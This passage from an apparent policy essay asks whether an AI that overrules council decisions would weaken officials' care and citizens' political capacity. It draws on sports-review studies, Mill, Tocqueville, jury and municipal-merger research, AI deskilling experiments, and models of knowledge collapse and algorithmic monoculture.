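Umpires could not have relied on the cameras very much, though, because players choose which calls to challenge, and their challenges corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. An AI that checked every council decision would give officials a much stronger reason to be less careful.

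Almog and colleagues also calculated how the umpires' response affected the system as a whole. If umpires had kept making the same mistakes as before, review would have left about 10.2 errors uncorrected in every 100 close calls. The actual figure was 9.0, so the response reduced uncorrected errors. But it would have made the system less valuable if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call.

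A council that behaved like these umpires would lean towards whichever mistake was less unpleasant to have corrected. Umpires have to call every ball, but if the AI reviewed only new rules, councillors could avoid being overruled by proposing nothing and leaving bad old rules in place. Whether a city got this inaction or its opposite, posturing, would depend on whether being overruled hurt a councillor more than looking idle.

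Officials may also follow a machine because doing so protects them from blame. Almog and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2026 paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, on American judges who received recommendations about bail. A lenient recommendation changed the judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk was the same. One explanation is that a judge who releases a defendant on a machine's recommendation is blamed less if the defendant commits a crime.

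### Baseball's new strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if he thinks it passed through the strike zone, and a ball if not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and the camera reading is final. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges up to 24 August, 53.6% of which overturned the umpire's call.

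They measured where umpires put the edge of the strike zone and how sharply umpires separated pitches on either side of it. In 2026 the edge moved towards the automated zone by more than the trend since 2015 predicted, while the sharpness stayed on its earlier trend. Umpires had changed where they put the edge, apparently without becoming any better at seeing pitches than they would have been anyway. But the league adopted a new official definition of the zone that year, so umpires may have been following the new rule.

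Lee and colleagues also compared what umpires did after the system overturned a call with what they did after it upheld one. After an overturned call, umpires tended to move the edge of the zone where the pitch had crossed in the direction of the correction for the rest of the game. The shift was statistically significant when the system changed a ball to a strike, but not when it changed a strike to a ball. By the start of the umpire's next game, neither shift was detectable, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

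Umpires seem to have become fairer in one respect. Before 2026, they generally called a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which made batting easier for them. The gap between these stars and other batters narrowed in 2026. According to Lee and colleagues, studies of football have similarly found that video review reduced referees' bias towards the home team without removing it.

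Umpires may also respond to the mere threat of a challenge. *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which Almog and colleagues cite, found that umpires' calls can shift within a game when one side poses a greater threat of challenging than the other.

### When having to answer for a judgment improves it

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many psychology experiments on whether people think better when they have to justify themselves, and concluded that accountability can reduce people's biases or make them worse. It helps most when people learn, before they have made up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how they reached their decision.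 People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards its view without much thought, while those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

An AI reviewer could be well informed and aim for accuracy, but officials would soon learn its views. A housing officer who has seen it block a dozen rules can guess what it will do with the next one, and if she can consult it beforehand, she doesn't need to guess. This gives her a reason to write whatever rule it will accept, much as baseball umpires moved towards the automated zone. If the AI is right, the rule will be better, but she may have learned only to predict the AI, which won't help her much with questions it doesn't review.

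The override in the housing example also comes after the councillors have voted and told tenants what to expect, so they are likely to defend the rule. They might think harder if they had to explain their reasoning to a reviewer before the vote, without knowing what the reviewer would conclude.

### How far politicians resemble umpires

An umpire finds out within seconds whether he was right, and hardly anyone disputes the answer. Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball. Almog and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a less reliable system, because they can reasonably contest its judgment or blame the machine for the reversal. Councillors overruled on a forecast of 40 evictions could easily do both. Since the rule never takes effect, nobody can show them that they were wrong. If embarrassment kept tennis umpires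 careful, it may do much less for councillors.

Sport also provides little evidence about research. An umpire's effort goes into watching a ball he has to watch anyway, whereas the housing officer has to decide months ahead whether to spend her winter researching a question. Umpires also don't need anyone's vote, so they have no reason to posture. The only evidence on research and posturing comes from the models, in which the effect can go either way.

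Officials would probably learn less from each correction than the evidence from sport suggests. A baseball umpire calls well over a hundred pitches in a game, all the same kind of decision, yet the effect of a correction was undetectable by his next game. A council may not write another housing-benefit rule for ten years. Whether government could use something like a player's challenge is discussed in "Ways to intervene that keep feedback alive".

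## What citizens lose when their decisions stop counting

A councillor can study an AI's past rulings and guess what it will allow, but most of her voters will hear only that the council voted for something that never happened. Long before anyone could build such a system, several writers argued that people become worse at governing themselves when someone else does it for them, even someone who does it well.

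### The good despot and his critics

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacked a common saying of his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. For the sake of argument, he granted the despot good laws, able officials and accurate news from every district, though he thought this would require a ruler who could see everything. Even then, Mill argued, one man of superhuman energy would be managing the affairs of a "mentally passive people".

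Mill's explanation is mainly about incentives. Very few people will go to "the trouble of thought when it is to have no outward effect", or train for work that nobody will let them do. They would stay shrewd about their trades and families, but understand public affairs the way someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry. He thought they would also care less about their country if they had nothing to do for it.

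John Stuart Mill considered a good despot worse than a bad one, at least in an advanced country, because bad government keeps people angry enough to resist. This part of his argument fits an AI that is right case by case better than it fits any emperor. Flint's residents kept protesting after they lost control of their city because their water was contaminated. People would have much less to organise against if an AI's overrides mostly spared them harm.

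Mill also imagined a despot who holds his power in reserve and allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. This is closer to the housing example, in which the council still makes most of its own decisions. Mill thought this ruler would avoid a considerable part of the evils of despotism, because people would keep developing political ability. But he expected public opinion to turn against the ruler eventually. The ruler would then have to give way, and so stop being a despot, or fight his own people. On this account, occasional overrides are less likely to weaken citizens' abilities than to cause conflict between citizens and the system.

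Mill's historical evidence is poor. He relied on sweeping claims about Greece, Rome and the supposed stagnation of "Oriental" peoples, a prejudice he shared with many of his contemporaries. He was more specific about how public duties educate people. He thought serving on juries and in parish offices gave lower-middle-class Englishmen a wider range of ideas than they would have got from working as clerks or shopkeepers alone. A juror has to weigh interests other than his own, usually alongside people who have more practice at it.

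Alexis de Tocqueville made similar claims about the United States in *Democracy in America* (1835), where he compared town meetings to primary schools. *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller, 2014) quotes his claim that juries, especially in civil cases, spread the judges' way of thinking to every citizen and make people feel their duties to society. His second volume (1840) describes a mild, protective government that looks after people's needs and lets them elect it every few years. Tocqueville doubted that the elections would help much, because people who had given up managing their own affairs would be bad at choosing who should govern them. The argument against overrides depends on this link between managing one's own affairs and choosing leaders well, because it claims that overrides make citizens' later choices worse.

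James Bradley Thayer worried about the effect of judicial review on citizens as well as legislators. In his biography of Chief Justice John Marshall (1901), he argued that when judges correct a legislature's mistake, the people miss the experience of fighting the question out and correcting the mistake themselves. He thought that if judges did this often and easily, it would "dwarf the political capacity of the people". In *Policy Distortion and Democratic Debilitation* (1995), the legal scholar Mark Tushnet used the term "democratic debilitation" for a similar effect, in which the public and its representatives stop debating constitutional questions because they expect the courts to settle them.

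The philosopher Cristina Lafont gives a different reason in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A shortcut, in her sense, promises better policy if citizens blindly defer to someone else, such as experts or an assembly chosen by lot. Shortcuts don't change what citizens believe. If an AI keeps the rent going to landlords, tenants who thought direct payment was fairer will still think so. They will live under a rule that they have no reason of their own to accept, and may undermine it or vote it down when they get the chance, even if they are as capable as they were before.

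Lafont still defends judicial review, which lets courts veto laws, because a citizen who takes a law to court can force everyone else to discuss whether it respects people's rights. By the same reasoning, an AI's override of an official would do less damage if it started a public debate instead of ending one.

### Three losses that need separate evidence

Suppose a tenant named Teresa went to every meeting about the housing rule before the AI blocked it. Afterwards, she might stop reading council papers and so have less political information. She might keep reading them but get out of practice at judgment, such as weighing her own wish to handle the rent against the risk to a neighbour who is bad with money. Or she might keep both her information and her judgment but conclude that nothing she does has any effect.

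These losses can occur separately and would have different effects. If Teresa stops believing her complaints can change anything, the council stops receiving them at once, even though she could still tell it exactly what was wrong. If she loses her judgment, she may keep complaining for years while her complaints become less and less useful.

### Whether people know more when they have more say

If people learn about politics because their decisions count, people who vote directly on laws should know more than those who only elect representatives. The economists Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer found this pattern in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?* (2004). Europeans knew more about the European Union if their country had held a referendum on it, and Swiss citizens knew more about politics if they lived in cantons with stronger rights to vote on laws.

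Referendums also bring leaflets, television debates and arguments at work, so people might learn from the campaign even if they never considered whether their vote mattered. And well-informed citizens may have demanded stronger voting rights in the first place.

Research on American states, about half of which let citizens put laws on the ballot, has been less encouraging. In *Do Ballot Initiatives Increase General Political Knowledge?* (2015), Nicholas Seabrook, Joshua Dyck and Edward Lascher compared similar voters in states with and without these initiatives. They found no relationship between initiatives and political knowledge, and suggested that a long list of measures may overwhelm voters. *How Initiatives Don't Always Make Citizens* (2008), by Daniel Schlozman and Ian Yohai, had already cast doubt on the wider claim that initiatives educate citizens.

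Surveys like these mostly ask about national politics, such as which party controls Congress. A Californian who spent a month arguing about a rent-control measure may know a lot about rents and still get those questions wrong. The studies also look at people who gain an extra say, and losing an existing say might affect people more. Still, the studies give little reason to expect that blocking a few council rules would noticeably change what the average voter knows.

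### What jurors do afterwards

Jury service allows a better test of Mill's and Tocqueville's ideas, because courts summon people who did not volunteer. For *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), Gastil, Deess and colleagues collected court records on 13,237 people who had sat in the jury box in eight American counties and matched 65% of them to voting records. *Compulsory civic duty and turnout* (2025) counts this study among the few with causal evidence that one kind of civic participation can lead to voting.

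The study compared jurors who deliberated with jurors whose trials ended before deliberation, for example because the judge dismissed the case. Among people who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections, later turnout was 4.3 percentage points higher for those who deliberated on a criminal jury that reached a verdict than for those whose trials ended early. The difference was 6.8 points if the jury deadlocked on at least one charge. Each additional charge the jury considered was associated with another 1.3 points of turnout.

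The 4.3-point figure was statistically significant at the 10% threshold but not at the usual 5%. There was no significant effect on people who already voted regularly or on civil jurors. Gastil and colleagues had predicted weaker effects in these groups, which makes it less likely that they picked out the one group that happened to show a result.

Civil juries are of special interest here because, as Hans and colleagues point out, American trial judges can set aside their decisions and regularly change the damages they award. Thayer might have expected jurors in that position to get less out of their service. But civil trials also differ from criminal ones in that they mostly concern private disputes, the public thinks less of them, the evidence is often technical, and many civil juries don't have to agree unanimously.

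Hans and colleagues therefore went back to the same records and compared civil juries with one another. Jurors were significantly more likely to vote after their service if their jury had to be unanimous or had twelve members. Judges can overrule these juries too, so the way jurors deliberate may matter more than whether they have the last word. This is tentative, because the researchers had started from a null result and then divided the cases in several ways, including by type of defendant and dispute, and each added comparison makes it more likely that one looks significant by chance.

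Evidence from deadlocked criminal juries supports the same conclusion. They deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with about three and a half for juries that reached a verdict, and their members' turnout rose at least as much. If hard discussion produces the benefit, citizens could keep it under an AI that sometimes overruled them, provided they went on arguing seriously. But while they argued, the deadlocked jurors had every reason to believe that their answer would decide whether someone went to prison. Mill doubted that people would make the same effort for an answer that had no effect.

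All of these results concern turnout, which is only loosely connected with judgment. The study does not show whether former jurors weighed public questions any better when they voted.

### Whether people stop believing they can have an effect

Internal political efficacy is the feeling that one understands politics well enough to take part, while external efficacy is the belief that the government will respond. A Danish reform let researchers study what happens to internal efficacy when people's local vote suddenly counts for less. In 2007 the national government merged municipalities that were too small, aiming for at least 20,000 inhabitants in each, and left others unchanged.

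In *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, Lassen and Serritzlew (2011) used surveys from before and after the reform to compare people in merged and unmerged municipalities. They concluded that living in a larger municipality substantially reduced people's sense of political competence. The comparison is strong because people had not chosen to move to a larger or smaller municipality, but the surveys measured only how competent people felt and did not test how much they understood.

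The damage does not seem to have been permanent. In *Democratic recovery after municipal reforms*, Christensen, Houlberg and colleagues (2022) analysed four surveys of about 17,000 Danes in total, from 2001 to 2021. The mergers had at first made people less satisfied with democracy, less trusting and less likely to feel well informed. Fourteen years later these effects had almost disappeared, although the municipalities were still large. The researchers concluded that people had reacted to the upheaval of the reform, not to the size of their new municipality. *The Effects of Sub-national Government Consolidations*, a doctoral thesis on the same reform, supports another possible explanation, that people's support for local government changed because the administration moved further away from them.

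How the government made the decision may matter too. Hegewald and Strebel (2023), in *The Effects of Jurisdictional Reforms on Political Disaffection*, studied Switzerland, where municipalities normally merge only if a majority of voters in each one agrees. They used a survey that re-interviewed the same people over twenty years, with around 70,000 yearly responses. Mergers did not reduce people's trust, satisfaction with democracy or sense of influence, and they increased interest in politics. But in the canton of Glarus, which imposed a merger on its municipalities in 2011, they found some evidence that both interest and satisfaction fell. One canton is weak evidence, and people in places that vote for a merger probably liked the idea already.

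A Norwegian study looked at a case closer to an override. Norway merged some counties in 2020, and on average this did not change people's trust in politicians. But trust fell in counties where residents had campaigned against the merger and the government went ahead anyway.

People seem to mind most when they have objected and lost anyway, as councillors and tenants who had fought for the housing rule would have. But a municipal merger happens once, while an AI could overrule a council every year. That might renew the grievance each time, or people might get used to being overruled, as Danes apparently got used to their new municipalities. Mill would consider the second outcome worse.

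### Skills that people hand over to AI

Some recent studies examine how the skills of individual doctors, students and programmers change when an AI does part of their work. None of these studies covers citizenship, and in all of them the AI only advised or helped.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. It covers only examinations done without the AI. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. If the two groups were alike, the doctors missed about one more patient with such a growth in every 17 they examined.

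The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the clinics did not choose at random which patients to examine without it. They also did more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found growths in about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. A loss of unaided skill should not, by itself, have made the assisted examinations worse too.

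Experiments on learning avoid this difficulty. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer away, and the third had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the hinting version by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the books-and-notes group, while those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as that group.

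The students who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less. This is worrying for citizens too, because people who don't notice they are losing an ability won't try to maintain it.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. Some who used it still scored well, mostly those who asked it for explanations as well as code.

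Other trials have found that AI can help people learn. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues describe a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student had one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that the instructors had carefully designed. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, but the tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students would remember later. In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone ran a six-week after-school programme in which students used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports that their test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from spending more time studying.

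AI can also help people learn about politics. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues asked people in Britain to research political questions using either a chatbot or web search. Both groups ended up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones, and they improved by about the same amount.

These results differ in large part because people asked the AI to do different things. Those who got finished answers tended to learn less than those who had to work through the problem with its help. An override is the extreme case of a finished answer, since people can't even try their own. But if an AI blocked the housing rule and then taught the whole city about rent arrears, residents might know more than before, even though the AI had taken the decision away from them.

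Losing the ability to oversee AI may also be a greater worry than losing the skills in these studies. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have set its goals. People could then stop doing many things for themselves without losing anything important, just as most of us have stopped using logarithm tables. They would still need to be able to question the AI's purpose, ask for reasons, challenge its decisions and refuse to follow them. Yao argues that people keep these abilities only by using them, so each task they successfully delegate can take away a chance to learn how to supervise the next. The paper is a philosophical argument without measurements, but it describes more precisely than the experiments do what citizens might lose.

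### If most citizens learn little from politics anyway

Citizens may not have much political knowledge to lose. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, in *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), found that Americans knew roughly as much about politics as they had fifty years earlier, although they had spent far longer in school. In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs had given a reason to expect this. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends her evenings studying housing policy gains almost nothing from it.

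Downs's point is a serious problem for Mill's argument about incentives. If people won't think when their thinking has no outward effect, an ordinary voter already has very little reason to think. Teresa's chance of deciding a council election may be one in several thousand, and an AI that blocks some of the council's rules makes that chance only slightly less valuable. And if people need to have an effect in order to learn, they learn little from casting a single vote in a large election.

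Mill partly anticipated this, because he expected most people to be educated by serving on juries and in parish offices, where one person's opinion can change the result. A single juror can prevent a unanimous verdict. A member of a tenants' association can get a clause added to a council rule, and a parent on a school board can save a bus route. An AI that overruled only national legislation would leave these opportunities intact, but one that overruled city councils and school boards would affect the places where ordinary people have the best chance of seeing their own reasoning make a difference. So an AI might do more harm to citizens' abilities by overruling many small local decisions than a few important national ones.

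Averages can also hide the people who matter most. In a city of 100,000, perhaps 200 people follow housing policy closely, among them a local reporter, a few landlords, some debt advisers and tenants like Teresa. If half of them gave up after the AI's third or fourth override, only one resident in a thousand would have changed, and no ordinary survey of political knowledge would detect it. But the council would have lost half the people who could tell it that a rule was failing. (The numbers are invented.)

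Most people can safely ignore housing policy as long as someone like Teresa is paying attention and can raise the alarm. This answers the objection only if people like her would give up, and they may be the least likely to. Many of them follow the subject because it is their job or because they enjoy it, and Mill himself made an exception for the few who like thinking for its own sake. Newark's parents kept protesting for years after their school board lost its powers. A tenant who came to one meeting because she was angry about her landlord would probably give up more easily, though she might have come to a second if the first had changed anything.

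## Models in which better answers leave a society knowing less

If people like Teresa stopped following housing policy, the city would lose their knowledge as well as their complaints. A debt adviser who works out why one family fell behind with the rent also learns something about arrears in general, and over the years she passes it on to colleagues, councillors and the local reporter. In several recent models of this kind of shared knowledge, AI gives people better answers to their own questions, but under some conditions the society ends up knowing less. The models are theoretical, and nobody seems to have fitted them to data from a real government yet.

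### How good advice can run down shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a February 2026 working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, describes a society in which good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the case at hand. For the debt adviser, general knowledge might include how quickly landlords now go to court, and case knowledge would include what this family earns and owes. She estimates both, and each estimate counts as right if it is close enough to the truth. In the simplest version of the model, getting only one right is worth nothing.

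People choose how much effort to put into learning about their own case. That effort also adds a little to shared general knowledge. But one person's addition is too small to change her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

The AI gives everyone an accurate recommendation about their own case, but in the basic model it adds nothing to general knowledge. People reasonably put in less effort, because the AI already gives them much of what they were working for, and so they also add less to general knowledge.

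The stock needs constant topping up because the world changes. Let *X*(*t*) be the stock in period *t*, measured as the precision of the shared estimate (one divided by its variance). Let *k* be what people add during the period, and Σ² how fast the world changes. Then

*X*(*t* + 1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(*X*(*t*) + *k*)].

Suppose that Σ² is 0.1, the stock is 3.58 and learning adds 2, raising the stock to 5.58. The variance is one divided by the stock, or about 0.179. Some of what people know then goes out of date, which adds 0.1 to the variance, for a total of 0.279. That corresponds to a stock of 3.58 again, so additions of 2 are just enough to sustain it.

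Under the paper's formula, people get the general part right with probability 2Φ(√*X*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to four levels of additions. It is only an illustration, because the additions and the accuracy on the case part are assumed, not derived from the model.

| Added each period | Stock this sustains | General part right | Both parts right, if the case part is right 70% of the time | Both parts right, if the case part is right 95% of the time |
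|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 94% | 66% | 89% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 84% | 59% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% | 47% | 64% |

Before the AI arrives, people add 2 and get the case part right 70% of the time, so they get both parts right 66% of the time. The AI raises accuracy on the case part to 95%, which raises the rate of getting both parts right to 89%. If additions then fall to 0.1, that rate eventually drops to 64%, slightly lower than before the AI.

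Joint success falls slowly, from about 85% after one period to 74% after five, and drops below the original 66% only in the thirteenth. Anyone who evaluated the AI after two or three periods would have found a large benefit.

With these numbers, effort must also fall far enough to cut additions by about 94% before people do worse than they did without the AI. If additions only halve, joint success settles at 85%, and people also save some work. So the example shows that accurate advice can leave people worse off, but it gives no reason to expect this unless they nearly stop learning.

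### When the stock falls to nothing

How far effort falls depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. In the model, effort *e* lowers a person's payoff by *e*^α/α, with α > 1, and people work until *e*^(α − 1) equals the reward for a little more effort. A 1% cut in that reward therefore reduces effort by about 1/(α − 1)%. Economists call 1/(α − 1) the elasticity of effort.

If the AI halves the reward and the elasticity is 1, effort roughly halves, and joint success in the example settles at about 85%. If the elasticity is 4, the same cut immediately reduces effort to a sixteenth. The stock then shrinks, which makes case knowledge less useful and lowers the reward further, so effort keeps falling.

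Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the stock can collapse to zero from a positive level only if the elasticity is above 4, which means α − 1 is below 1/4. This is because when the stock *X* is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X*², while the reward for effort is proportional to √*X*. People therefore choose effort proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/[2(α − 1)]. When α − 1 is below 1/4, that power is greater than 2, so as *X* approaches zero, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed to maintain the stock.

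Even when people are this responsive, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above that threshold, every society loses all its general knowledge.

When α − 1 is above 1/4, people are less responsive and the stock of knowledge always settles above zero, but the more accurate the AI is, the lower that level. Under a further technical condition, welfare (the value of people's decisions minus the cost of their effort) rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point, then falls, and tends to zero as accuracy about cases grows without limit. This matters for the argument about overrides because people can end up worse off even as the AI's advice on each case keeps getting better.

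The results also assume that case knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. The paper's example is a doctor who can describe a patient's symptoms exactly but doesn't understand the disease. Sometimes, though, a good recommendation works even for people who don't understand the reasons for it. If the AI tells the debt adviser to file a particular form by Friday, the family may keep its home even if she has no idea why. The more often AI advice works like this, the less harm a shrinking stock of general knowledge does.

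Finally, there must be no full substitute for human learning. If the AI produces some general knowledge itself, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, though more accurate advice about cases still lowers it. They also show that any improvement in how people pool what they have learned raises welfare if nothing else changes.

### What the critics say is missing

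In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that the model identifies a real cost, but they think its most important assumption is wrong. They argue that AI already adds to general knowledge, and their main example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. If these effects are large enough, the stock of general knowledge might grow even while people put in less effort. The original paper allows for both effects in its extensions, so the dispute is about how large these effects are.

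They also point out that nobody has estimated the elasticity of effort, on which total collapse depends. They expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have to keep learning to protect their licences and reputations and to avoid being sued, whereas someone whose effort nobody monitors might stop at once.

The best evidence they cite comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The model would predict this if programmers were getting private answers and no longer leaving public ones. But the fall does not show that programmers collectively know less, because they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis, where researchers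 cannot count them, or spent the time they saved on harder problems.

Kallel and El Louadi add that people have predicted mental decline before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, for example, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi take these past failed predictions as a reason to doubt the next one, though they concede that AI differs from writing because it can do people's reasoning for them instead of just storing it.

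They also describe a loop in which the AI gets worse as the stock of knowledge shrinks, because it draws on what people know. They treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. In the basic equations, however, the AI's accuracy about cases never changes. That version is more relevant here because the harm occurs even though the AI's advice doesn't get worse.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model lives for a single period and learns only to solve their own case. Real societies have overlapping generations, including older people who spend much of their time passing on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies help to raise children long after their own have grown up. Their reward doesn't come from solving their own cases, so an AI that solves cases needn't discourage them. If they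 add to the stock of knowledge in every period, whatever anyone else does, it cannot fall to zero.

This is correct, but the amount they add matters. If the city's experienced advisers and housing researchers contribute 0.1 in the earlier example and everyone else stops contributing, joint success is 64%, slightly below the 66% before the AI. If the specialists contribute 0.5, a quarter of what the whole city used to add, joint success is 80%. A fairly small group could therefore prevent the harm, as long as it stayed productive.

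An override might make that harder, because an experienced adviser can learn nothing from a blocked policy. In the model's terms, she might work as hard as ever and still add less.

### When the AI or its users get worse

Two other models from 2026 reach similar conclusions in different ways. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) assume that AI gets worse as more people use it, because companies train new versions on the output of old ones. Machine-learning researchers call this model collapse. In their model, people work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their part by hand, do it with AI, or do nothing.

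In one numerical example from the paper, each person's work by hand takes 2 units of effort and gives each of two partners 2.25 units of benefit. Without AI, everyone works by hand and ends up with 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5 units of effort, and at first the work is just as good, so people switch. The quality of work done with AI falls as more people use it, and switching stops when half of them do. By then, that work is worth only 1.75 to each partner. A person who uses AI saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 in benefit, so she gains nothing. Her partner also loses 0.5, and the average person ends up with 2.25 instead of 2.5.

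Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would have done the task without AI and the AI deteriorates so much that some of them go back to working by hand. AI improves welfare on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, even if the AI deteriorates.

In this model the AI's work gets worse, so the model has little bearing on an AI that stays right case by case. The assumption that AI trains on earlier AI output may also fit some systems better than others. A program that writes articles may well train on articles that earlier programs wrote, but one that forecasts evictions can train on court records, which show whether an eviction happened regardless of who predicted it.

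Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, keep the AI constant and let its users' skills change. At any given level of skill, more help from AI makes people more productive. But it also leads them to put in less effort and so develop less skill, which can lower average output. In an invented example, a skilled housing officer handles 10 cases a week without AI and 11 with it, and an unskilled one handles 4 without and 6 with. If 80% of officers are skilled without AI but only 40% with it, average output falls from 8.8 cases to 8, although the AI makes both kinds of officer faster.

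The loss here falls on the people whose skills decline, or on their employer, and is consistent with some of the experiments on students and programmers in "What citizens lose when their decisions stop counting". An employer who noticed it could train staff or have them handle some cases unaided. The loss in the knowledge-collapse model is harder to prevent because it falls mostly on other people, which leaves no single employer with enough reason to pay for the remedy.

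### One AI for everyone, or many local ones

A society might keep more of its knowledge if different places used different AI systems. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a simple model of how opinions spread. Everyone starts with one piece of information and repeatedly moves their opinion closer to those of the people they listen to, until they all agree.

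Even without AI, the final opinion can be poor because some people have too much influence. Suppose a city has twice as many private tenants as council tenants, and everyone's information is equally good. The private tenants' information should count for two-thirds of the final opinion. If tenants talk mostly within their own group, the private tenants' information can count for almost four-fifths.

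The paper then adds an AI that trains on everyone's opinions and passes a summary back to them. Its designers can choose how much weight to give each group. But if the AI updates quickly, it soon trains on opinions it has influenced, and it may strengthen the distortion. The paper considers a range of conditions, in which people are more or less segregated and rely on the AI to different degrees. Some choices of weights improve matters across that whole range when the AI updates slowly, but practically none do above a certain speed.

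In the last part of the paper, there are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two local AI systems, each trained on the group that knows its topic, give better results on both topics than no AI. Replacing them with a single global system makes results worse on at least one topic. For example, private tenants might know most about landlords, and council tenants about the council's repairs service. Training the global system mainly on private tenants would then improve results on landlords and worsen them on repairs.

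This result depends on the global system using the same weights for every topic. A system that gave more weight to private tenants on landlords and to council tenants on repairs could avoid the problem, and a very capable AI might well do this. The model is also limited to pooling information that people had at the start. Nobody in it tries a policy and learns something new, so it cannot show what a city loses when an AI blocks a trial.

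### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Critics of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone uses the same algorithm for the same kind of decision, often compare it to planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even without such a disaster. In the paper's model, two employers hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate ranking that is available to both.

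In an example worked out with one of the paper's ranking models, two cities each want a housing officer. The three applicants would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either city, and the cities choose in random order. Each city's own panel puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, while a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both cities switch to the algorithm, the average value of the first hire rises from 7.14 to 7.39, but the average value of the second falls from 5.27 to 5.00, so together the cities do slightly worse.

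The second city does worse because it now repeats the algorithm's mistakes. If the first city passes over the best applicant, an independent panel in the second city might spot her. Each city would still choose the algorithm, because that gives it a better result whatever the other city does.

The losses in the paper's examples are modest. In one, the two employers lose about 4%, and in another, with three employers, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some ranking models, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm makes up for the repeated mistakes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

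This result does not carry over easily to the housing rule, because every city can adopt the best rule, while only one can hire the best applicant. If an AI picks the right rule for all the cities, they lose nothing by using the same one.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject several popular complaints about monoculture, such as the claim that it must leave more people without jobs, but they see some force in two objections about information, which apply more directly here. One is that several different algorithms can correct one another's errors, much as Condorcet's independent voters do. The other is that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar options over uncertain ones that might turn out better.

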